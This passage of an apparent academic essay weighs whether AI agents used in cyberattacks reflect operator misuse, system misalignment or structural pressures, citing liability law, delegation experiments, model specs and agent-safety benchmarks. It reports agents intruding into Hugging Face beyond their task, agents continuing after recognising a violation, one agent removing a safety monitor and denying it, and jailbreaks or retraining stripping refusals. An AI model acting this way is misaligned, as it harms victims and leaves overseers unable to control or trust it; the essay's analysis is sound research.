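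The natural-probable-consequence model covers offences that nobody ordered. Hallevy's example, which Kingston retells, is a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory that identified an employee as a threat to its mission and pushed him into a machine, killing him. Under a similar rule in American law, someone who helps with one crime may be liable for another that was its natural or probable consequence, if they knew some criminal scheme was under way. The people who program a factory robot normally know of no such scheme, but the operator in the clinic case knew of one from the start, so the model suits a malicious operator better than it suits the people in Hallevy's example.

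The remaining argument is about probability. An outage is a likely enough result of sending unsupervised software through a stranger's network at night. The injury was less likely, because it also required a clinic to depend on that particular server, its doctors to have no other record, and one of them to give the wrong medicine. A court could reasonably hold the operator liable for the outage but not for the injury.

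Under the direct liability model, the agent is the offender. Kingston finds it easy to attribute the physical act to an AI system but much harder to attribute a guilty mind, so he thinks the model has most scope in strict-liability offences such as speeding, which require no guilty mind. An agent with no information about the clinic would be hard to convict of any offence that requires knowledge. It is also unclear what a court would punish. Hallevy (2015), in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls the criminal liability of machines an "odd consequence", though he thinks it inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change. Convicting the agent would be no reason to acquit the operator who sent it.

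### Vague goals and the intentions behind them

So far the operator has had a definite purpose, but people who delegate to machines may prefer not to have one, or at least not to state it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this.

The first two studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for every point they reported, so reporting a six instead of a two gained them four cents. The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways. The second, with 801 people, let those in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The table gives the share of participants who were completely honest. For the second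 study's delegation groups, it counts only those who delegated.

| How the reports were made | Honest participants, both studies |
|---|---|
| The participant reported the rolls | About 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule telling the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| The participant trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which ranged from honest to always reporting a six | About 50% |
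| The participant set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The differences between these conditions are far too large to be due to chance. The uncertainty range for the dial was 8 to 19% in the first study and 10 to 25% in the second. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest, since a dial lets them avoid spelling out the lie.

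The results suggest that a vague goal mostly lets operators avoid stating a clear intent, not avoid forming one. In a separate check on the example sets, the most common prediction of how a machine trained on each set would behave was correct. Anyone who turns a dial towards profit, in a task where only false reports can raise the profit, must also have a fair idea of what will follow, so it is hard to say that they lack intent.

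But operators usually instruct today's agents in words, and the effect was smaller when people used words. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from human helpers. Independent readers put the share at 40%, so some writers may have hinted at more cheating than they admitted.

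The larger difference was in obedience. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 people and four language models. When an instruction called for outright cheating, three models complied 98% of the time and the fourth, Llama 3.3, complied 79% of the time. In a second task, declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human helpers complied with only about 25 to 40% of such instructions across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the rates may be different now. But in Feinberg's terms, the trigger was much lighter for machines than for people, and an operator who knows this has good reason to expect the agent to obey.

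Participants in the die-roll task could earn at most 60 cents, so the stakes were far lower than in extortion. The recorded attackers also seem to have been aware of their purpose, since they chose victims, approved break-ins or demanded money. Vague instructions matter more in a case like Krook's, where a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and is shocked to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that this user is not liable because they never intended a crime.

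An operator who tells an agent to make money, and prefers not to know how, falls between that user and the extortionist. Krook suggests that a person hired by an agent may have a guilty mind through wilful ignorance if they suspect a crime but ask no questions. The same reasoning could apply to the operator. If it does, a vague goal takes a case out of the misuse category only when the operator did not foresee the crime.

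Proving what an operator foresaw is harder. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* ("scienter" means guilty knowledge) warns that prosecutors may struggle to find anyone criminally culpable when an AI agent commits the misconduct. Kingston describes an older case that raised a similar problem. A British teenager, charged with flooding a computer system with traffic, told the jury that a malicious program had launched the attack from his computer and then erased itself. The jury thought this might be true, and an operator could say something similar about an agent. But instructions to an agent often leave a written record, which Krook expects courts to use as evidence. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can delete that record, but what they did is still misuse even if nobody can prove it.

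### Harm beyond the plan

The clinic case is a harder test of the misuse view because the operator did not seek the patient's injury. Defenders of the view can reply that people are also responsible for some harms they don't intend. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) distinguishes three broad grades of fault in criminal law: intent, recklessness and negligence. Roughly, a person with direct intent wants the result, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, and a negligent person fails to take reasonable care. An operator who leaves an agent alone overnight in a network that other businesses depend on is at least negligent towards those businesses and their customers, and probably reckless if the operator knew that agents sometimes break things.

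How far this reply extends depends partly on the kind of harm. According to Krook, a user whose agent commits a larger crime of the same kind is generally responsible for it, and the test is whether they foresaw it as possible. Krook does not hold the user responsible for an unrelated crime that they neither intended nor foresaw. Stealing a second company's customer list would be the same kind of harm as stealing the first, while injuring a patient would be a different kind. Krook takes the foresight test from older English cases on accomplices, but in 2016 the UK Supreme Court held that foresight is only evidence of intention and cannot replace it.

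The old poison cases differ from the clinic case in what the defendant intended. In Saunders & Archer, which Krook also discusses, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, she passed it to their child, and a court convicted him of murdering the child. The poison reached a victim he had not intended, and in Michael it was delivered by a messenger the mother had not intended, but in both cases the poisoner meant to kill and somebody died. The operator in the clinic case intended no physical harm to anyone.

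*Novus Actus and Beyond* justifies the legal saying that "intended consequences are never too remote" in a way that shows why it does not help here. An unlikely route to a forbidden result does not excuse someone who intended that result, because they already had sufficient reason not to act. Without that intention, a person has a reason to hold back only if they can be expected to foresee the result.

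The operator whose agent attacked the clinic probably could foresee enough. Under what Honoré calls the risk theory, wrongdoers answer for the type of harm that their act made more likely. In his example, someone wrongfully blocks a path, forcing a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, most people would blame whoever blocked the path, but if a passer-by throws the walker in, they would blame the passer-by. The agent shut down the server deliberately, which resembles the throw, but the operator had sent the agent, so the case is more like the fall. Much then depends on how the risk is described. The patient's injury is included if the risk is "disruption to anyone who relies on this network", but not if it is "loss of confidential data".

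The UK Supreme Court's decision in Hughes sets a further limit. An unlicensed and uninsured man was driving carefully when a car swerved into his path, and its driver, who was overtired and high on heroin, died. The court held that the unlicensed man had not caused the death, although it would not have happened if he had stayed off the road as the law required. He could have been held to have caused it only if some fault in his driving had contributed to it. This limit does little to help the operator, because the intrusion itself was wrongful and the shutdown was part of it.

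Even if the operator is to blame for the patient's injury, it does not follow that the injury is misuse. Anderljung and Hazell require an intentional use of AI to achieve a harmful outcome, and a reckless person is not trying to achieve the harm. A getaway driver who runs over a pedestrian has done something very serious, but few people would say that he used the car in order to hit her. The injury counts as misuse only if the category is widened to include any harm that results from a deliberately wrongful use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's phrase about using AI "in an unethical manner" is broad enough for that. But the wider category includes events with the same mechanics as an accident, in which an agent took a damaging step without information about who depended on the server.

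### Whether a malicious operator closes the responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that autonomous systems can do harm for which nobody is to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) traces the argument to a 2004 essay by Andreas Matthias. Blame requires some control. A driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. Matthias argued that the designers, owners and users of a machine that keeps learning may be in the same position, since its behaviour changes over time and they can neither predict nor fully control it. Blaming the machine makes little sense, which leaves a responsibility gap.

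In 2007, Robert Sparrow illustrated the argument with an imagined autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow held that blaming the programmer or the commanding officer could be as unfair as blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. He also held that a machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. He concluded that armies must not use such weapons.

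Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument, either responsibility traces back to human beings, who can then answer for what the machine did, or it traces to nobody, and the demand for a culprit was mistaken. The second possibility will not satisfy everyone, since an unmet demand for a culprit is roughly what worried Matthias. *Find the Gap* argues more persuasively that people constantly act with incomplete knowledge and control, and that if this were enough to remove responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects to Tigard that, although one can take action against designers afterwards, it is hard to ensure that the action tracks harm attributable to the system. That is a real problem in the case of developers, but less of one when an operator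 ordered the harm.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more directly useful for malicious operators. He counts something as a responsibility gap only if nobody is responsible for what a system did and the system's autonomy is the reason. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she cannot control or predict, without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly responsible because she was negligent, and she would be more so if she had known the risk was high or had wanted people to get hurt. A gap can therefore arise only if neither carelessness nor malice caused the harm. Königs doubts that anyone has specified when such gaps occur, and adds that they may not matter much if they do.

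If the operator sought the harm, that is enough to call it misuse. Sparrow's argument depends on a commander who did not want the surrendering soldiers dead, and Königs is surely right that Sparrow would not excuse one who did. GTG-1002 wanted secrets and its agents stole some, and the agents' autonomy in choosing what to search does not excuse the people who sent them.

When an agent causes harm that a malicious operator did not plan, the malice was directed at something else, so the blame has to rest on carelessness. It usually can, but the case is harder if the operator is a thief who tests the agent beforehand and tells it to copy one file and touch nothing else. An engineer who took that much care over a delivery vehicle might be blameless if it still hurt someone, because people accept a little risk in return for deliveries. Nobody has any reason to accept a risk for the sake of a theft,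 so the thief cannot plead reasonable care and is to blame even for fairly unlikely injuries.

The remaining case is an injury that nobody could have expected. A human burglar can cause one too, by tripping over a cable that turns out to power a neighbour's medical equipment, and nobody calls that a responsibility gap. On Königs's definition, an AI agent creates such a gap only if the injury was unforeseeable because of the agent's own choices. This is possible, but it becomes harder to claim as more reports appear of agents doing damage that nobody asked for. An operator who has read about the Hugging Face intrusion may not know what an agent will do overnight in a stranger's network, but does know that it may do something unplanned.

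## The case for calling it a failure of the system: the agent should have refused

An operator can be fully to blame for an attack that the agent should nonetheless have refused to carry out. If a bank clerk empties a customer's account because a stranger phoned and asked for the money, the stranger is a thief, but the bank will still want to know why the clerk handed it over. People who classify an agent's attack as a failure of the system reason in the same way, since the developer meant the model to refuse such work and it didn't.

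"Accident" is an awkward word for a result that somebody wanted. "Misalignment", one of the two categories into which Shah and colleagues split accidents, fits better.

### One attack, two definitions

In their scheme, misuse depends on what the user intends and misalignment on what the system knows. Both require harm against the developer's intent, so a single event can meet both definitions. Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse to help with extortion, but an operator gets the model to write a ransom note anyway. The operator intended harm, the model had the text of the threat, and the harm went against the developer's intent.

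Shah and colleagues expect such mixtures, but in their example, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person, so both sides have a bad purpose. The ransom note required only the operator's bad purpose and the model's obedience. Different parts of their paper suggest different answers on whether that is enough to count as a mixture. The overview separates misuse from misalignment by which actor has bad intent, and it describes the AI in misalignment as "an adversary". That description doesn't obviously fit a model that writes a ransom note on request.

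The fuller definition, under which the harm must have an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse, doesn't require bad intent. Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two faults in training, either of which could produce an agent that helps criminals. In specification gaming, the training target is flawed, for example because the developer rewarded finishing a task much more often than declining one. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns something that fits its training examples but goes wrong in new situations. If every harmful request in training was short and blunt, the model may have learned to refuse requests worded that way, and may then help with a burglary spread over two hundred politely worded steps.

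They also propose a principle called informed oversight, which can serve as a test. An overseer can rule out misalignment by knowing everything the system "knew" when it acted and correctly endorsing what it did. In 2025, an extortionist's agent read victims' financial accounts to work out how much to demand. An overseer at Anthropic with the same information as the agent would have rejected the demand. By this test the agent was misaligned, even if its user was pleased with the result.

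### Four agents that comply

How far this argument applies depends on what the agent knew and what its developer wanted. Suppose four agents, each running on a different model, break into the same company and copy its customer list for the same thief.

The thief tells one agent that the company has ordered a test of its defences, and supplies a forged contract. Nothing the agent finds on the network contradicts the story. The developer didn't want the theft, but the harm depends on a lie about the outside world that the agent had no means of detecting. Shah and colleagues would normally classify such harm as a mistake, but only if the user neither asked for it nor intended it. This user intended all of it, so under their scheme the theft is strictly misuse and nothing else. "Mistake" is still the natural word for what the agent did, and it is useful because it draws attention to a possible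 remedy, which is to give agents some way to check a contract.

Another agent is told the same story but has reason to doubt it, for example because the contract names a different company and the staff are plainly trying to shut the intruder out. The agent writes in its reasoning that the work may be unauthorised but carries on, much as some of OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. This case best supports the system view. The agent had the relevant facts and went ahead anyway, so the theft is misalignment as well as misuse.

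The suspicious agent and the deceived one differ less than their written reasoning might suggest. Under the broad meaning that Shah and colleagues give to "knowingly", a system knows whatever researchers could train a probe to find in it. A probe is a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity. If a probe showed that an agent had registered the job as probably criminal, the agent would count as knowing, even if it never wrote down a doubt. Some agents that look deceived from the record would therefore count as suspicious.

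A thief with an open-weight model can skip the cover story and train the model further until it stops refusing. Shah and colleagues explicitly count modifying a system as a way to misuse it, and they note that such training can often remove safeguards. Whether the retrained agent is also misaligned depends on who counts as its developer. The company that published the model did not want the theft, but the thief trained it last, and it does what the thief trained it to do, so its compliance is not a malfunction. Any failure came earlier, when the company published a model whose refusals were so easy to remove.

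The remaining agent runs on a model whose developer never taught it to refuse. The developer may have wanted it that way, perhaps because it sells to professional hackers. In that case the theft doesn't go against the developer's intent. Both definitions require that it does, so the theft is neither misalignment nor misuse, even though a thief used an AI system to rob a company. Anderljung and Hazell avoid this problem because their definition of misuse doesn't mention the developer.

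Alternatively, the developer might have been horrified by the theft but skipped refusal training to save time. The agent's compliance would then be consistent with how it was built, though not with what the developer wanted. Shah and colleagues would probably call this agent misaligned, since they count training that leaves the right behaviour unspecified as a cause of misalignment, but the developer would still be at fault.

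An agent can also change from one case to another within a single task. OpenAI's agents, which ran with weakened safeguards, were doing what their developer wanted when they attacked the software in the test, but not when they went on to use much the same techniques against Hugging Face.

### Operator, developer or law

The phrase "against the developer's intent" makes the developer the judge of whether an agent has failed. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, instead describes misalignment as models behaving in ways the user did not intend. By that standard the suspicious agent is aligned, since its user got what he wanted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, told Nolan that the models at Hugging Face had been inventive but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal" which OpenAI had set. OpenAI, however,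 writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later as the work of models resorting to misaligned strategies.

The law is a third possible judge. The table shows how the four agents fare under each.

| Agent | Operator's intent | Developer's intent | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Worked | Failed, but had no way to know | The break-in was unauthorised, but the agent had no guilty knowledge |
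| Suspicious | Worked | Failed | Failed |
| Retrained by the thief | Worked | Failed by the publisher's intent, worked by the thief's | Failed |
| Never taught to refuse | Worked | Depends on whether the developer minded | Failed |

If we judge an agent by its operator's intent, an agent that does what a criminal wants hasn't failed. Judging it by the developer's intent is better, but a careless or indifferent developer could set standards so low that nothing counts as a failure. The law is at least public, and it doesn't change with the company that trained the model.

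Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argued for the legal standard in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the Fordham Law Review. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their proposal that developers should design advanced agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. The argument draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. That law developed on the assumption that human agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law". An accountant who falsifies a client's books commits an offence even if the client ordered it, so clients cannot easily profit by delegating illegal work.

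An AI agent has no such obligation and can't be imprisoned, so a criminal who replaces human helpers with software also gets rid of the people who might have refused. The experiments of Köbis and colleagues, in which machines carried out dishonest instructions far more often than people did, suggest that losing those people matters. Under O'Keefe's proposal, an agent that knowingly helped with a burglary would be defective no matter who had built it. This includes an agent whose developer didn't mind it helping with crimes, a case that the scheme of Shah and colleagues doesn't name.

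This proposal is hard to apply. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many areas of law rely on human concepts such as intent, which do not transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. In Britain, unauthorised access to a computer is an offence only if the person knows that it is unauthorised. The deceived agent would be innocent even by this human standard. Finding the suspicious agent at fault would require deciding what it means for a model to know something, and the idea of intrinsic reasons is one possible answer. The paper also warns that conduct that is harmless when a person does it may cause damage when AI systems do it very fast or in large numbers. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get round the rules against manipulating financial markets, so an agent could do harm without breaking any law.

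It also matters whose law the agent follows. Anthropic judged GTG-1002 to be state-sponsored, and its operators may have been acting legally under that state's law. An agent that followed only its operator's national law might have had no reason to refuse.

None of this has delayed the spread of agents. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni once predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that society has not rejected them. For now, developers largely decide what their agents ought to refuse.

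### What developers tell their models to refuse

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company intends its models to behave. Under the October 2025 edition, models should obey instructions except in specific categories that require them to refuse or to give only a safe form of help. A "chain of command" ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own root rules first, followed by instructions from businesses that build on its models and then those from users. The root rules, which no customer can override, mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, directly injure people or break the law. The Spec therefore already contains a form of law-following, although the requirement comes from OpenAI.

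OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The new edition has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It doesn't require complete obedience, since firm limits remain where people need protection, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

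Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. The description of the root rules now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. A thief's order to copy a customer list would seem to violate both of the newly emphasised rules. Under the new edition, the model also must not get round a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly, which is relevant to agents that hand tasks to one another.

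Two changes about side effects are relevant to the clinic case, in which an agent stealing a customer list shut down a server that held patient records. The model should now treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. Someone could exploit that exception by lying to the model. OpenAI also moved the general duty to control side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice.

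The operator in the clinic case gave no instructions about side effects, so the default would apply. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm under the new edition includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. An agent that switched off a stranger's server without finding out who used it would not meet that standard. On OpenAI's terms, it would have failed twice, by agreeing to the theft and by shutting down the server. The patient's injury is therefore fairly easy to classify as a failure of the system, but harder to classify as misuse because the operator never sought it.

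The Spec sets out which instructions a model should refuse, so a model that obeys one of them has broken the rules. OpenAI's lists of risks in the same document seem to support the misuse view, because they separate the harm a model does by obeying from the harm it does by going wrong. The 2025 edition named three sources of risk: misaligned goals, errors in execution and harmful instructions. The 2026 edition lists manipulation by third parties, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or from businesses building on it. But these lists record where the trouble began, which is consistent with the view that the model should have stopped it.

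A deceived agent can also easily change category from one list to another. In 2025, OpenAI classified a model misled by instructions hidden in a website under misaligned goals. That case would now count as third-party manipulation. Mowshowitz would keep harmful instructions separate from third-party manipulation and restore the old distinction between misaligned goals and errors in execution, making four categories.

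Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the revision has widened the difference. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution does include a few absolute prohibitions, one of them on helping with cyberattacks that are clearly meant to do harm and could cause substantial damage. Relying on character should help most when a job is plainly wrong as a whole but no listed prohibition covers it. It also makes failure harder to establish afterwards, because the model may not have broken any particular rule.

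A developer's published rules are poor evidence of how its models behave, though they are good evidence of what it intends. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the revision, as Constantin notes, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### How often agents comply

AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to measure compliance with harmful requests. It consists of 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and cybercrime, and each requires the model to use simulated tools over several steps. Its results appear in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a review of 40 benchmarks by Li, Fung and colleagues (2026). The review reports that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, completed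 48 to 55% of the harmful tasks without any attempt to trick it. The figure rose to 73% with a jailbreak, which is stock wording designed to defeat refusals.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting lesson from AgentHarm is that a model can refuse to talk about a crime and still commit it. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that won't describe malicious software but will run a command that downloads and starts it. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would miss this.

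More recently, Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four benchmarks covering obedience to malicious users, resistance to instructions hidden in web pages or other data, and the pursuit of goals by unacceptable means. If some models were safer than others in general, the benchmarks should have ranked them in roughly the same order, but the rankings barely agreed. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and 0 when they don't agree at all, was 0.10, a result that chance alone would easily produce (p = 0.94). Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks test different things. Still, a model's good score for refusing malicious users is no assurance that it will follow the rules when breaking one would help it finish a legitimate task.

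Li and colleagues' review also covers the suspicious agent. It cites a benchmark, ODCV-Bench, which showed that leading models can recognise that they are violating a constraint and proceed regardless. An agent that obeys a criminal fits two of the review's ten risk categories. Direct misuse covers agents that carry out harmful tasks at a user's request, and goal misalignment includes "sycophantic compliance", in which agents carry out harmful requests to satisfy the user. Both describe the same behaviour, and the definitions of Shah and colleagues overlap for the same reason.

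Agents are built for long tasks, which seem to make refusal less dependable. Li and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% once the model was working with more than 100,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). They also describe a failure that can happen without a malicious user. When an agent's working memory fills up, its software summarises the earlier text and can leave out a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". In real incidents, agents have then taken destructive actions that their users had explicitly ruled out. An agent several hours into a break-in might lose an instruction to stop in the same way.

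Most of these benchmarks run in artificial environments with restricted tools, and Li and colleagues find that the realism of the environment affects how safe an agent appears, so actual attacks are a useful check. Refusals, however often they occurred, did not stop the many operators in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

### The picked lock

A sceptic may say that all this mistakes obedience for a fault. When a burglar picks a lock, nobody says the lock has had an accident, because its pins moved as their design allowed and the burglar took advantage of that. *Superintelligence and Law* quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that machines in proper working order "are not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". The sceptic could answer that a machine can embody only the law its builders gave it, and that an agent which follows instructions is in proper working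 order. OpenAI's 2025 Spec even called the assistant "fundamentally a tool".

Comparing the agent to a lock leaves out how much information the agent has. A lock responds to the position of its pins and has no information about who is at the door or why. The agent that wrote the extortionist's ransom notes had processed the facts that made the job a crime. If its developer trained it to stop when it encountered such facts, it did not work as designed when it continued.

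The sceptic overlooks that a lock can be defective. If it opens with a hairpin, the owner can take it back to the shop, and the burglar still goes to prison. GPT-4o in the AgentHarm tests was closer to such a lock, since it did about half the harmful tasks for anyone who asked. GTG-1002 needed a false identity and specially built software, which makes it more like a skilled lock-picker.

The sceptic is right about some agents. If a thief has retrained an agent, or its developer was happy to sell to thieves, the agent is working as its latest maker intended, and is defective only by a legal or other outside standard. The deceived agent is a hard case for a different reason. It was able to judge its task and judged correctly on the information it had.

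An agent also has to use its judgment to help honest users. Shah and colleagues want safeguards to block misuse without blocking the good uses of the same abilities, and an agent that refused every intrusion would fail the security firms that test their clients' defences. Li and colleagues found that benchmarks often score only safety, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such a test. Saying that an agent should have refused is therefore fair only if it had some way to tell the criminal's request from an honest one. No honest user would ask for a ransom demand addressed to a real hospital whose files the agent has just copied, but a request to list the programs running on a server could nearly always come from an honest user.

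## The case for calling it structural: changing one actor would not prevent it

An agent that refuses to help a thief break into a company's server does not necessarily protect the company. The thief can try another model, or download one and train it until it stops refusing. If he gives up, the badly protected server is still there for the next thief. People who call attacks by agents structural think this is normal. They think the amount of harm depends mainly on how cheap the tools are, how slowly organisations repair their software and how hard developers compete, and that any one operator or agent makes little difference.

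To test whether a risk is structural, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether changing one actor would alter the level of risk. They also ask how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the AI that people build.

### How agents change the incentives of attackers and defenders

For criminals, the main change is that a large attack can take fewer people and less money. One criminal ran a team of agents from a victim's cloud infrastructure. ITPro reported that the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that captured thousands of login credentials, a scale usually associated with larger and richer groups. If one person can do a group's work, many more people can consider carrying out such attacks.

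Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted in 2019 that many analysts expected AI to help attackers in cyberspace more than defenders. They feared that this would worsen the "cybersecurity dilemma", in which even states with purely defensive aims can feel pressure to break into other states' networks before a crisis starts.

Attackers appear to have become busier, based on Google's counts of software flaws. They exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August 2026 (about 18 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month) (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

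Google attributed the rise to faster use of dangerous known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", which are flaws that nobody knew about. Its separate count of exploited zero-days shows no clear trend before 2026, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, as Paganini (2026) reported in *Google GTIG: 90 zero-day flaws exploited in 2025 as enterprise targets grow*. AI can also help criminals find unknown flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the first confirmed case in May, though the criminals' own errors probably spoiled that attack.

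Known flaws are useful to attackers because they can study a fix to work out the flaw it repairs. exploit_agent relied on this, and Google thinks other attackers may also be using AI to compare the old and new versions of programs. Researchers are also using AI to find flaws so that software makers can fix them. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Each disclosure helps protect organisations that update quickly, but it also makes attacks on slower organisations easier.

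A flaw in BeyondTrust software shows how harm can occur without any misconduct among the defenders. A research agent from the company Hacktron AI found the flaw on its own. Within four days of public disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups had joined in by the end of the week. Between them, they stole data and installed more malware. It was reasonable to find and disclose the flaw and to publish a repair, but all six groups learned where to look from these steps combined.

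It is unclear whether those six groups used AI. Part of the rise in exploited flaws could also be due to more flaws being disclosed, even if attackers' methods had stayed the same. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation, but the evidence is stronger for discovery.

### How competition shapes the agents that companies release

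Customers pay for agents that can read unfamiliar code, find its faults and run commands for hours without supervision, and the same skills are useful to an intruder. A developer that held these skills back would probably lose customers to one that didn't.

Companies seldom announce that they released something early to beat a rival, so it is hard to show that this pressure has made any particular agent less safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the problem may arise without a conscious decision, through "normalisation of deviance", the process by which people in an organisation come to accept departures from their own standards because earlier departures did no visible harm. The paper compares AI development with three historical disasters and argues that AI companies may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice". They could complete every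 safety check and still drift, because the same habits affect how they carry out the checks.

Organisational drift may be part of the reason OpenAI missed the warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion. It is not the whole reason, because a single manager who understood the signs could have stopped the tests.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, combines the two directions of influence in one framework. "Antecedent structural causes" are circumstances that produce dangerous AI, such as a race that leads a company to release a model before testing it properly, or software developers' custom of publishing their work openly, which gives hostile groups the newest models at the same time as everyone else. He accepts that openness has great benefits and comes in degrees. "Antecedent AI system causes" run in the other direction, as when a language model lowers the technical barriers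 to an attack. In the third category, "deleterious feedback loops", the two influences strengthen each other. For example, American limits on chip exports to China, which arose partly from distrust, encouraged a black market and sped up China's own chip-making.

In the latest version of the paper, from May 2025, Kilian traces all three categories to trust, power and incentives, at levels ranging from individuals and companies to states and the whole world. His feedback loops fit the BeyondTrust case well. Defenders' agents find more flaws, the disclosures give attackers more to exploit, and faster attacks give defenders more reason to search. The framework doesn't measure how strong such a loop is, and Kilian proposes simulations to measure it. He also concedes that deciding which cause came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

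### Removing one operator, one tool or one model

The withdrawal of ARTEX, a popular attack tool, in the autumn of 2026 was a partial test of the structural view. ARTEX is a Chinese-made framework that combines AI agents with tools for surveying a target. Such frameworks are meant for testing a client's defences with permission, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes how attackers have used them for highly automated intrusions.

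ARTEX's author withdrew it on 8 October. A month later, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, researchers had found more than 1,400 copies exposed online, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people still offering it for anyone to download. On 29 November, YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reported that modified copies and a paid edition remained in use. One copy contained a backdoor, so whoever ran it risked being hacked too. Marchive (2026), in *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend*, described a wave of attacks using agentic AI that began in Asia in September and was still spreading in December.

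Much the same happened to CyberStrikeAI, a similar tool from the security company ThreatBook. The company discontinued the open-source version after attackers abused it, but independent copies were still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

Withdrawing a tool after people have copied it therefore seems to achieve little. The number of exposed copies doesn't measure the effect precisely, because some probably belong to honest testers and there is no matching count from before 8 October. The author may have had much more influence before the release, since never publishing ARTEX might have prevented some attacks or at least delayed them. But CyberStrikeAI suggests that someone else would have supplied a similar tool, though perhaps not as soon or as good.

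Jailing one operator may not help much either. Suppose, for illustration, that six groups are attacking the same known flaw, and each has a 30% chance of breaking into a particular server that still has it. If their chances are independent, at least one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Jailing one group reduces this to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the groups all use the same tool, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and jailing one of them will help even less. Installing the update, by contrast, removes the danger from that flaw altogether.

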